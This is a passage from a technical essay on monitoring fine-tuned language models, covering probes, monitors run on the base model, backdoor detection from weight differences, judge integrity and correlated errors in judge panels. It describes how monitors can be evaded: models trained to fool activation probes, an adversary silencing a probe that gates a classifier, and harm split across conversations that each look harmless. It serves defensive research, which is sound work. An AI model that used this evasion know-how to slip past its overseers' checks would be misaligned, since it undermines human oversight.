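Cunningham, Peng and colleagues didn't fine-tune the shared layers after fitting their monitors, so the best evidence comes from probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes to two chat models, then updated the models in ordinary ways without changing the probes. He scored each probe on how well it ranked positive examples above negative ones, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. After fine-tuning with LoRA, the score fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, and in 14% it ended below 0.70, which he counts as unusable. Merging the adapter into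 the weights made almost no difference. Across all the updates, probes for private information were affected most, with large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for probes for harmful requests.

These results look worse than the near-perfect scores that Cao and colleagues' probes kept after fine-tuning. Part of the difference may be that Cao's probes read the last word of the request, whereas Duan's read the end of the formatted prompt. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also reports that probes can keep working on a model's successors.

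The information a probe reads usually remains in the model even when the probe stops working. Duan fitted new probes to the fine-tuned models and recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a smaller recovery. A probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as reinforcement learning changed the model, and refitting raised it only to 0.792.

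A probe can also fail while its score hardly changes, because the score depends only on the order in which the probe ranks texts. If an update raises or lowers every total by the same amount, the order stays the same, but many texts may cross the fixed threshold. In 11 of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons before and after public model updates, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled or fell by at least half. The table shows the two most extreme cases, both for Mistral-7B models.

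| | Original to chat version | First to second chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged, before | 1.0% | About 1% |
| Harmless prompts flagged, after | 15.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Harmful prompts flagged, before | 39.6% | 73.8% |
| Harmful prompts flagged, after | 79.1% | 36.5% |
| Ranking score, before | 0.917 | 0.978 |
| Ranking score, after | 0.911 | 0.973 |

An operator would soon notice the false alarms in the first case. In the second, the probe missed nearly two-thirds of harmful prompts, and the only visible sign was fewer alarms. The operator can correct the false-positive rate by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and setting a new threshold.

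All these updates were benign, but *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) and Shire and Kim both report on models trained to evade activation monitors. Fresh labelled data helped in both cases. In the first, a newly fitted probe could still read the property that the old one had stopped detecting. In the second, harmful prompts that the defender had held back revealed a loss of detection that the checks needing no new labels had missed. However, Shire and Kim designed this test after seeing the attack's results, and none of the attacks was designed to defeat it.

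Refitting also requires the right examples. The probe in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* detected harm in new codes much better once its training included some coded requests. In the same study, harm was readable along at least 100 orthogonal directions. A defender can therefore fit many different probes, but any single one may miss harm that appears along other directions.

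### Running the monitor on the base model

A defender who has a clean copy of the base model can avoid the problem. The altered model answers the user, then the base model processes the conversation without generating any text, and the monitor reads the base model's activations. The adversary can still choose the text but can't influence the weights that turn it into activations, so the monitor is fully separate from the altered model. The monitor also always receives activations from the model it was fitted to, so later fine-tuning of the altered model can't make it out of date.

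A monitor that reads the base model's activations can't use knowledge that only the altered model has. If the base model can't read a code, as the unaltered GPT-4 couldn't, its activations are unlikely to show whether a message in that code is harmful.

The second pass also discards the computation that produced the answer. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested how much that matters. Their monitors had to predict whether a user's hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some read the activations from the original run, and others read activations from the same model as it processed a changed version of the conversation. In a comparison across four models, the scores were:

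| What the monitor read | Score |
|---|---|
| The original run | 0.96–0.98 |
| The same words in a different format, or with a note that this was a replay | 0.95–0.97 |
| A paraphrase | 0.87–0.91 |

Overall, the original run beat the best alternative by at most 0.014. Its advantage was larger when paraphrasing the request would have changed the model's answer. Oldfield and colleagues used the same weights for both passes. The loss from using an alternative may be greater when a base model reads an altered model's answer, because the base model would not repeat the computation that led to that answer.

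Another drawback is that the operator has to run a second full-size model. A company that sells fine-tuning could avoid this by letting customers change only the later layers. Activations at a given layer depend only on the text and on the weights up to that layer. If a monitor reads layer 20 and fine-tuning changes only layers 21 to 40, the monitor gets the same activations as it would from the base model, without a second pass. But customers get less flexible fine-tuning, and the monitor again lacks whatever the model learned from fine-tuning. The restriction is also useless against an adversary with write access, who can change any layer.

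### Monitoring the change in the weights

A defender with both sets of weights can also subtract one from the other. If W₀ is a weight matrix in the base model and W is the same matrix in the altered model, the difference is ΔW = W − W₀. If the adversary merged a low-rank adapter into the weights, ΔW is the product BA of the adapter's two matrices, apart from rounding.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use this difference to find out what fine-tuning taught a model. Changing a layer's weight matrix by ΔW changes the layer's output by ΔW times its input. Suppose ΔW has rows (3, 0) and (4, 0). For the input (2, 7), the output changes by (6, 8), and for the input (−1, 5), it changes by (−3, −4). Both changes lie along the direction (0.6, 0.8), as does the change for any other input.

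A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks any ΔW down into a sum of such one-direction changes and ranks them by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is the input pattern that triggers a change, each u is the direction of that change in the output, and each σ is the change's strength. A merged adapter whose B has four columns produces at most four terms.

The method takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. It then runs the altered model on ordinary conversations and records the smallest and largest cosine between each direction and the model's activations. Later, it flags any text that produces a cosine outside the range for that direction, because the model is making unusual use of something it learned in fine-tuning.

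If n − 1 ordinary conversations have set the range for one direction, the next ordinary conversation has a 1/n chance of giving the highest value so far and a 1/n chance of giving the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. In this case, the trigger made the models comply with harmful requests.

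| How the model acquired the backdoor | Triggered responses flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four types of trigger | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, a fifth type of trigger | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, three types of trigger | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |

They suggest that the 67% reflects trigger words that also occur in ordinary conversations, such as "2024". But when they trained a similar model with unusual trigger words, the rate rose only to 70%. In another test, the method flagged between 36% and 95% of questions on topics that developers had trained models to forget.

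These figures measure unusual text, not harm. If the trigger already appears in the conversations used to set the normal range, the method may treat it as normal. The method still relies on the altered model's activations, since only the directions come from the weights.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that examines an adapter's weights without running the model. It summarises the structure of each adapter's ΔW in 20 numbers and passes them to a small classifier trained on known good and bad adapters. The classifier labelled every test adapter correctly for three model families. The detector doesn't use activations, so an adversary can't fool it by manipulating them, but the adversary still chose the weights it examines.

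Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their method is "not adversarially robust". In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several methods that look for differences in weights, activations or outputs. The best method translates changes in the weights into words, and in 11 of 12 cases its ten highest-ranked words included one describing the backdoor. But when they altered the models to avoid detection, no single method withstood both evasions they tried.

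They also trained control models on the same prompts but with normal answers. One method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as highly in these harmless models, so it had detected the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor.

The difference between the original and altered weights contains everything the adversary changed, whereas activations show only how the model processes the texts that the defender tries. But it is hard to work out what millions of changed numbers will do.

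### Which adversary does each design withstand?

In diagnosis terms, a probe that the defender owns is a fault-free tester because nobody has tampered with it, but its evidence comes from the model under suspicion. If an adversary can choose activations that the probe classifies as harmless, the probe reports 0 (no fault) for a faulty model. Its coverage for that alteration is then zero, and its verdict is no more informative than the model's self-test.

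A judge that reads only the output also depends on something the altered model produced. But the output is what reaches the user, so an adversary who wants it to cause harm can only disguise it, for example with a code that the user can read and the judge can't. Activations are easier to manipulate because different activations can lead to the same text.

| Monitor | Ordinary fine-tuning | Data-only adversary | Write-access adversary |
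|---|---|---|---|
| Probe or retrained layer, left unchanged | Often becomes inaccurate | No guarantee | Fails if the adversary adapts to it |
| Probe or retrained layer, refitted after each change | Usually works | Can work if the labelled examples include the adversary's kind of harm | No guarantee |
| Monitor on the base model's activations | Unaffected | Works for text the base model understands | The same, if the defender has a clean copy |
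| Comparison of weights | Can mistake harmless changes for backdoors | Worked on most backdoors tested | Fails if the adversary adapts to it |

The weakness also matters when a probe controls which outputs reach a separate monitor. In the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 94.5% of conversations never reach the separate classifier. If an altered model were guarded this way, an adversary who silenced the probe would also keep harmful outputs from the classifier. An operator can limit the damage by sending the classifier a random sample of outputs, regardless of what the probe detects. If the sample is one output in 20 and the model writes 100 harmful outputs, the chance that none of them reaches the classifier is about 0.6%.

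## What must a separate monitor have, and what does it still miss?

A judge that has its own weights and reads only the altered model's outputs doesn't depend on activations that the adversary may have shaped. If the operator can also be sure that nobody has tampered with the judge, diagnosis theory gives a much stronger guarantee, because one tester known to be fault-free can replace the fault-free majority that Theorem 1 otherwise requires. But the guarantee assumes that this tester recognises every fault it examines, and monitors of language models miss many.

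### Why one known-good tester is enough

Theorem 1 requires 2t + 1 units because any t of them might be the faulty ones.

Suppose the observer knows from outside evidence that one unit, m, is fault-free, and m tests every other unit. Because m is fault-free, its test results are correct, so the observer can use them to identify all the faulty units, even if every unit except m is faulty.

A known-good unit also reduces the number of tests needed. Finding ten faults among 21 units in one step takes at least 210 tests without such a unit, but 20 tests are enough to find up to 20 faults when one is available.

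A chatbot with a separate judge is a system of two units. If either might be faulty and each reports that the other is, the operator can't tell which to believe. If the operator knows that the judge is intact, the judge's result establishes whether the chatbot is faulty.

This knowledge has to come from outside the system. Failure rates could help with ordinary faults. In Maheshwari and Hakimi's scheme, a unit's weight grows without limit as its chance of failure approaches zero, so a known-good unit outweighs all the others together. A good record proves little against an adversary, and the operator needs reasons to believe that the adversary can't reach the monitor.

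### What makes a monitor trustworthy

The adversary must not be able to change the monitor's weights unnoticed. An operator can check for changes with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file of any size. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same hash when the hash function is a strong one such as SHA-256. The operator records the hash after testing the monitor and computes it again whenever a server loads the file. A match shows that the weights are the ones the operator tested, but not that they were good to begin with, so the first copy has to come from a trustworthy source.

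The monitor also must not train on data from the adversary. An operator could break this rule by accident, for example by fine-tuning the monitor every month on customer complaints about blocked answers. Anyone who can file a complaint then becomes a data-only adversary against the monitor. The operator can still update the monitor with examples from other sources, as long as they test the new version and record its hash.

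The adversary must not be able to edit the monitor's instructions either. The operator can easily keep the judging prompt on its own server, but the text being judged may also contain instructions. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, points out that a language model receives instructions and data in a single stream, and nothing in its design keeps them apart. His layered defence against planted instructions raised the share of attacks that an unmodified Gemma 4 model withstood from 27% to 94%. Against attackers who adapted to the defence, the figure was 87%. The model was answering questions, not judging harm, but a judge that reads hostile text has the same weakness.

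Finally, code outside the altered model must enforce the verdict. Computer security calls such code a reference monitor and requires it to be tamper-proof, run every time and be small enough to verify completely. Shkolnikov argues that giving a model a list of rules to enforce on itself fails this standard, because it "asks the untrusted component to serve as its own reference monitor". In his system, a short program decides which actions may go ahead using only the source of each instruction, not its content. He proved that untrusted text cannot authorise an action, even if the model's supplier is hostile.

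No such proof is available for judgements of harm, which depend on what a text says. The operator can instead have a language model judge each output and a short program act on the verdict. The program releases an output only if the verdict is "harmless", and blocks it if the verdict is missing or unreadable. The operator can prove that the program always does this, but can only measure how accurate the model's judgements are.

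### Who can meet these conditions?

A company that sells fine-tuning is well placed to meet these requirements because it holds the weights of both models, runs the training, and controls the path from the altered model to the customer. Microsoft says its AI platform runs entirely on Microsoft's own servers, with no connection to the models' original developers while the models are running. A data-only adversary who uses such a service sends in a file and receives answers, but has no access to the monitor in between.

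When a model runs from downloaded weights, whether a monitor can help depends on who the adversary is. If the user is the adversary, no monitor can stop them, because they can delete it and run the model alone. A developer who publishes weights can include a monitor, but can't make anyone use it.

A user who is the victim of the tampering, such as a small firm that unknowingly installed an altered model, can meet all the conditions itself. The firm needs a judge from another source, a hash to verify that judge, and a few lines of code that block flagged outputs. It can also compare the main model's hash with the one the developer published. A match shows that the file is the developer's original, but a mismatch means little if the firm meant to download a fine-tuned version, since harmless fine-tuning also changes the hash.

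In that case the firm can examine how the weights changed. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, describe a method called TRACE, which needs only the altered weights and a trusted copy of the base model. It uses reference copies of the base model that the defender has fine-tuned on harmful answers, on refusals or on ordinary tasks. Let μ_C be the average change in the weights of the harmful copies, and let μ_N be the midpoint between the average changes of the other two groups. TRACE then finds the non-negative numbers γ_C and γ_N that best fit the unknown change:

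ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

The score is γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N), apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For example, if γ_C is 0.3 and γ_N is 0.9, the score is 0.25.

Bao and colleagues fine-tuned 760 models on mixtures of harmful and ordinary examples. Within each of four model families, the score's rank correlation with the share of harmful examples was at least 0.986. The score was also much higher for models trained to answer harmful requests than for models trained to refuse the same requests, so it responds to more than the presence of harmful subjects in the training data. In four kinds of test, it separated harmful fine-tunes from others with average results between 0.91 and 1.00, where guessing gives 0.5.

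TRACE is a good screen for models fine-tuned on openly harmful answers. But its score measures resemblance to the reference copies, so a model altered in some other harmful way may score low. An adversary with write access also chooses the numbers that TRACE reads.

### What an intact monitor can miss

The proof for unit m relies on complete tests. Duarte and colleagues describe a test as thorough enough to settle whether a unit is faulty, and *Generalized PMC model for the hybrid diagnosis of multiprocessor systems* (2017) assumes that a fault-free tester can always detect a fault. The unaltered GPT-4 was a fault-free tester, but its coverage was very low. It flagged 4.2% of coded answers as harmful and labelled 91.1% "unclear".

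*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models auditing mathematically and separates three factors: whether a fault leaves a record the auditor can examine, how likely the auditor is to notice the fault in that record, and how likely the auditor is to report it. The model's numbers are assumptions, not measurements, but the separation is useful. If a monitor notices 95% of the harm in its records and reports 99% of what it notices, it reports about 94% of the harm that leaves a record and none of the harm that doesn't.

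Some harmful fine-tunes cannot be detected by checking texts one at a time. Davies, Winsor and colleagues showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) that an adversary can make a model harmful using only training examples and later conversations that each look harmless on their own. They demonstrated this only on multiple-choice questions, but they expect it to apply more widely.

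Probability theory explains why a better judge would not help. Let x be one training example or conversation. If x is equally likely to come from a harmful fine-tune and from a harmless one, then

P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless) = 1

and by Bayes' rule, reading x doesn't change the probability that the fine-tune is harmful. If it was 1% before, it is still 1% afterwards. A judge could flag x, but it would flag honest customers' texts equally often. This resembles two sets of faults that produce the same syndrome, where no method of analysis can tell them apart.

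The judge is therefore limited by a lack of evidence. Nobody has corrupted it, and even a perfectly honest and knowledgeable judge would face the same limit. Coded text poses a different problem because the evidence is on the page, and a judge that learns the code can read it. In tests by Davies and colleagues, monitors based on OpenAI's o1-mini that looked for rule violations and anything suspicious blocked 66 to 77% of conversations in the two codes from 2024. They blocked far fewer of the conversations that were each harmless on their own.

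### Adding up evidence from many outputs

The result covers only monitors that judge samples separately. A monitor that compares many samples may find a pattern that no single sample shows. Davies and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because training files can be very large and most of a model's conversations may be irrelevant.

*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) shows how evidence can accumulate. In its example, a company that charges by the word might secretly fine-tune a model to give longer answers than the advertised version. An auditor sees only the answers but has the advertised model, π_ref, and a model of what the secret fine-tuning would produce, π_M. After t answers, the evidence is

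L = log[π_M(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] + … + log[π_M(yₜ)/π_ref(yₜ)]

where π(y) is the probability that a model gives answer y to the question asked. The auditor raises the alarm as soon as L exceeds log(1/α). If the company is honest, each ratio averages 1, and so does their product. The chance that the product ever exceeds 1/α is then at most α, however long the auditor keeps watching.

For a false-alarm limit of 1%, the threshold is log 100, or about 4.6. The auditor needs about 46 answers if each adds 0.1 to the total on average, and about 4,600 if each adds 0.001. In either case, a monitor that judged each answer separately would have found nothing to report. The auditor must guess roughly what the fine-tuning changed, which is easier if it was done by a company with a known incentive than by an unknown adversary.

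*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) starts with less knowledge and addresses fine-tuned models that give slanted answers on one task, such as summarising. It uses changes in the model's next-word probabilities to find the tasks that fine-tuning taught it, then checks whether the same slanted content recurs in the answers. Weaker alterations get lower detection scores, so they are harder to find.

A monitor can also use evidence from outside the model's text. *CANARY* (2026) reports that when only 1 to 5% of the training examples are harmful, the harm affects the model's activations but doesn't appear in its ordinary outputs. This evidence is hard to read, however. When Bao and colleagues ran CANARY on their own altered models, it separated harmful models from harmless ones with a score of only 0.66 to 0.73.

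### An auditor that sees the training file

The auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built combines evidence from the training file with answers from the original and fine-tuned models. It gives each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. If the score is above a threshold, the company blocks the model before the customer can use it.

The eight harmful fine-tunes in the test included the two codes from 2024, behaviour that only a secret trigger switches on, and a file in which 1% of the examples were harmful. The five harmless ones were also difficult cases, including one that taught a model Kashmiri and another that used insecure code for teaching purposes. The agent's detection rate depended heavily on its tools.

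| What the agent could use | Caught with no false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training file | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions, file, and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus a summary of the whole file | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
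| The same, plus the ability to run programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The training file matters because many of the harmful models gave harmful answers only when the question used the right code or trigger, which the agent could learn from the file. The summary helped with the file that was 99% harmless, since an agent that reads only a few examples will probably miss the harmful ones.

The last two rows are almost equal at 5% false alarms, so the jump from 4.2% to 56.2% at 1% may not reflect a large benefit from running programs. Each row uses only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-positive rate means a single false alarm. One or two unusually high scores for a harmless model can therefore raise the threshold enough to sharply lower the detection rate. One false alarm in 100 audits is also compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and the uncertainty is even greater because the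 audits covered just five models.

Some of the false alarms were about models with real weaknesses. The Kashmiri model, for example, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. A strong auditor will find such weaknesses, so part of the disagreement is about which models count as harmful.

Combining audits made the results steadier. Egler and colleagues had one agent review the reports of ten others, with the option to investigate further. When the agents could only read the file and question both models, this arrangement caught 49.4% of the harmful fine-tunes with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent.

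Suppose again that a company hosts 100,000 fine-tuned models, of which 1,000 are harmful. At a detection rate of 56.2% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the agent would catch 562 harmful models, miss 438 and raise 990 false alarms. In the earlier example, self-classification caught 496 when half the harmful fine-tunes had corrupted the judge. The agent would catch more harmful models than self-classification if more than about 43% of the harmful fine-tunes had corrupted the judge. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, because its detection rate comes from fine-tunes chosen to be hard to detect, while self-classification's rate comes from an intact judge reading plain text.

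Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight harmful fine-tunes, but none was the kind that Davies and colleagues described. An adversary could also upload data that the agent can't understand, or text meant to mislead it. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent and failed, but they warn that a more skilled adversary might succeed.

### What providers run in 2026

Providers publish more about what their safeguards are than about how well they work. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, states that the company tests each finished model in 13 categories, including violence and illicit advice, and blocks the model if too many answers in a category fail. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations.

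OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and active customers won't be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. The closure removes one route for data-only adversaries, but existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so they still need monitoring. Other companies still sell fine-tuning. Early in 2026, Microsoft promised to keep offering it for GPT-4o until at least September, and to let customers use the resulting models until March 31, 2027.

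Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, published in 2025, describes two checks. The fine-tuning service screens the training file and stops the job if it finds too much harmful content. After training, it runs simulated conversations with the model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds for either check.

Providers also monitor models while customers use them. Microsoft runs classifiers on both the prompt and the answer, and its service returns an error if either exceeds the limit for a category. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes its filters as a barrier that doesn't directly influence the model's behaviour. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says the company may use automated tools to look for violations of its own rules and the model developers' rules.

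These filters largely meet the integrity conditions, because they have their own weights and the provider's software enforces their verdicts. However, Microsoft and Google Cloud let customers adjust thresholds for many kinds of content. This helps an honest customer, such as a hospital that has to discuss injuries. But if the customer is the adversary, any setting they can relax gives them control over part of the monitor, so the provider has to limit how far they can relax it.

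The larger weakness is incomplete coverage. Filters on prompts and answers mostly check one exchange at a time, and Davies and colleagues showed that this kind of monitoring is limited. Tests after training examine the whole model, but Egler and colleagues found that a standard set of harmful requests caught only 19.4% of harmful fine-tunes. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that layered checks can catch openly harmful training data, but that covertly harmful data has passed through them. Google Cloud warns customers that "motivated attackers may still succeed" against its models' default protections.

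Google Cloud may also store a customer's prompts for up to 30 days, but only after its classifiers have detected suspicious activity. Investigators can then compare many prompts. An adversary whose conversations all look harmless might never trigger the logging that could reveal a pattern across them.

### How the failures differ

A self-judge and a separate monitor can both pass a harmful output, but an operator can do more about the separate monitor's mistakes.

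| Cause of the missed harm | Can the defender see it? | Can the defender measure it in advance? | Would a better monitor help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alteration corrupted the model's own judgement | No | No, because it depends on the adversary | No |
| The separate monitor can't understand the text | Often, if it can answer "unclear" | Yes, for the codes and subjects tested | Yes |
| No single text contains enough evidence | Not from single texts | Partly | Only with access to more evidence |

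When an altered model wrongly judges its own output "harmless", the verdict looks the same as a correct one. If a separate monitor answers "unclear", the operator at least knows the text is in doubt and can block it or have a person review it.

A defender can measure a separate monitor's detection rate in advance because the monitor's weights don't change between the test and its use. The defender can make harmful practice models, as Egler and colleagues did, and count how many the monitor catches. As long as the hash of the monitor's weights matches, the results apply to the monitor now running. Results for a self-judge no longer apply once an adversary has altered it. Even for a separate monitor, the measured detection rate is an average over the harmful models the defender thought to make. An adaptive adversary will look for one that the monitor misses, so the detection rate in use may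 be lower.

The harm a monitor misses for lack of evidence is harder to measure. The defender can predict that a monitor that reads one conversation at a time will miss harm that only appears across several, but not how often adversaries will exploit this. Giving the monitor the training file, the base model or a longer record of conversations might help, but replacing it with a more capable monitor that sees the same evidence would not.

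When a monitor fails because it lacks knowledge, progress in AI helps the defender, as it did with the two codes from 2024. A company that has kept its customers' training files and fine-tuned models can check them all again with a newer monitor and find harmful models that the old one passed.

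## How many independent judges are enough?

An operator needs a panel of judges only if it has no single monitor it knows is sound. A firm that downloads safety classifiers from three developers, for example, may think each is probably sound without being certain of any. It can have all three judge every output and follow the majority. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a safety test for chatbots that look up documents, uses classifiers from Meta, Google and Allen AI in this way. It counts a response as unsafe if at least two flag it.

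By Theorem 1, a panel that may contain t corrupt judges needs at least 2t + 1 members. A panel of three can therefore tolerate one corrupt judge, and a panel of five can tolerate two. But these numbers hold only if no single alteration can corrupt several judges at once.

### Voting on an output and testing the judges

Theorem 1 is about units that test one another to find out which are corrupt, whereas the judges on a panel usually just vote on whether to release an output.

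A voting argument gives the same number. Suppose at most t of n judges are corrupt, the honest ones are always right, and software releases an output if at least k judges call it harmless. A harmful output can get up to t "harmless" votes, all from corrupt judges, so k must be at least t + 1 to block it. A harmless output is guaranteed only n − t such votes, from the honest judges, so k can be at most n − t if the output is always to be released. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 2t + 1.

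An operator who cares only about stopping harmful outputs can use as few as t + 1 judges by requiring all of them to approve, since at least one is honest. But any judge can then block a harmless output, whether through corruption or by mistake.

The 2011 survey by Duarte and colleagues describes an intermediate method, in which an observer gives several units the same task and compares their answers in pairs. Under a rule that Chwa and Hakimi proposed in 1981, two fault-free units always match and a faulty unit never matches a fault-free one, but two faulty units may match or differ. An earlier model by Malek assumed that two faulty units always differ, which makes diagnosis possible with as many as n − 2 faulty units out of n. That assumption fails for judges whose verdicts have only two possible values, because two corrupt judges that pass the same harmful output match. It may be reasonable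 for a long calculation, which can go wrong in many ways.

Under Chwa and Hakimi's rule, a vote can also identify the corrupt judges. If at most two of five judges are corrupt and the vote splits three to two, the two in the minority are corrupt. In practice, a corrupt judge may be right about everything except the outputs the adversary wants released, and an honest judge that makes a mistake looks corrupt. A dissenting vote is therefore a reason to investigate a judge, but it doesn't prove that anyone has tampered with the judge.

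### Can corrupt judges be counted one by one?

Suppose each of five judges has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that exactly three are corrupt is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. Adding the chances for four and five brings the chance of a corrupt majority to about 0.9%.

Now suppose all five judges come from one checkpoint (a saved set of weights), there is a 10% chance that an adversary has tampered with it, and any tampering corrupts all five. The chance of a corrupt majority is then 10%, the same as for a single judge. Engineers call this a common-cause fault. The middle column of the table shows a milder case, where the judges are otherwise independent but some event has a 1% chance of corrupting all of them.

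| Judges | Independent | Independent, plus a 1% common cause | All from one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 1.1% | 10% |

If a common cause has a 1% chance of compromising every judge, the risk never falls below 1%, however many judges the operator adds. If three of the five judges share a checkpoint, that checkpoint alone decides the majority, and the risk is again 10%. If only two share a checkpoint, the risk is 2.8%, the same as for three independent judges.

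A five-to-nothing vote for "harmless" could mean that every judge is sound or that every judge is corrupt, like an all-0 result in the ring that Preparata and colleagues studied. The likelihood of the second explanation depends on what the judges share. Suppose that 1% of outputs are harmful, that each judge has a 10% chance of being corrupt, and that honest judges are always right while corrupt ones always say "harmless". With five independent judges, about one unanimously approved output in ten million is harmful. With five judges from one checkpoint, the same unanimous vote is wrong about one time in a thousand.

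Even the figures for independent judges may be too low. An adversary who has corrupted one judge has a reason to target the others, so the 10% chances are unlikely to be independent. A cautious operator would set t based on how many judges one adversary could reach, rather than by multiplying probabilities.

### Programs that different people wrote

Honest judges can also fail together if they make the same mistakes. Software engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, in which several people separately write the same program and the system uses the majority result. The method should be highly reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

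Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from one specification and had instructions not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before they ran it on a million random cases and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

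Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together, and in two of those cases eight did. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 cases with more than one failure, and the difference is far too large to be chance.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles themselves, which isn't true when the computer rounds its results. More than one forgot that three points can also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero. Knight and Leveson found that the shared faults they examined all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder,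 so different people make mistakes in the same places.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper covered a single small problem and concluded only that such systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low, because failures would be too rare to show whether they coincide.

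### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Language models have more in common than the students' programs did, including much of their training text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On a second set of questions and 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. The rate was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher for pairs of more accurate models, even when they differed in both company and architecture.

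Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such overlap does to a panel. Nine models from seven families decided whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct for each of 1,000 items. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

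independent votes. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with the 0.02% that independence would predict.

People disagree on many of these items, so part of the error may be a matter of opinion. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. It was worth 1.99 votes when choosing the better of two responses, a task closer to judging harm. Having the judges reason step by step before answering the first task made their errors more correlated.

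Correlations between pairs of judges don't determine how often a whole panel fails. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as independence predicts. If all three are independent, they are all wrong an eighth of the time. But if either all three are wrong or exactly one is, and these four outcomes are equally likely, they are all wrong a quarter of the time. If instead either none is wrong or exactly two are, again with four equally likely outcomes, all three are never wrong at once.

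In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model predicts from the pairwise correlations. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Models' errors overlap similarly on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

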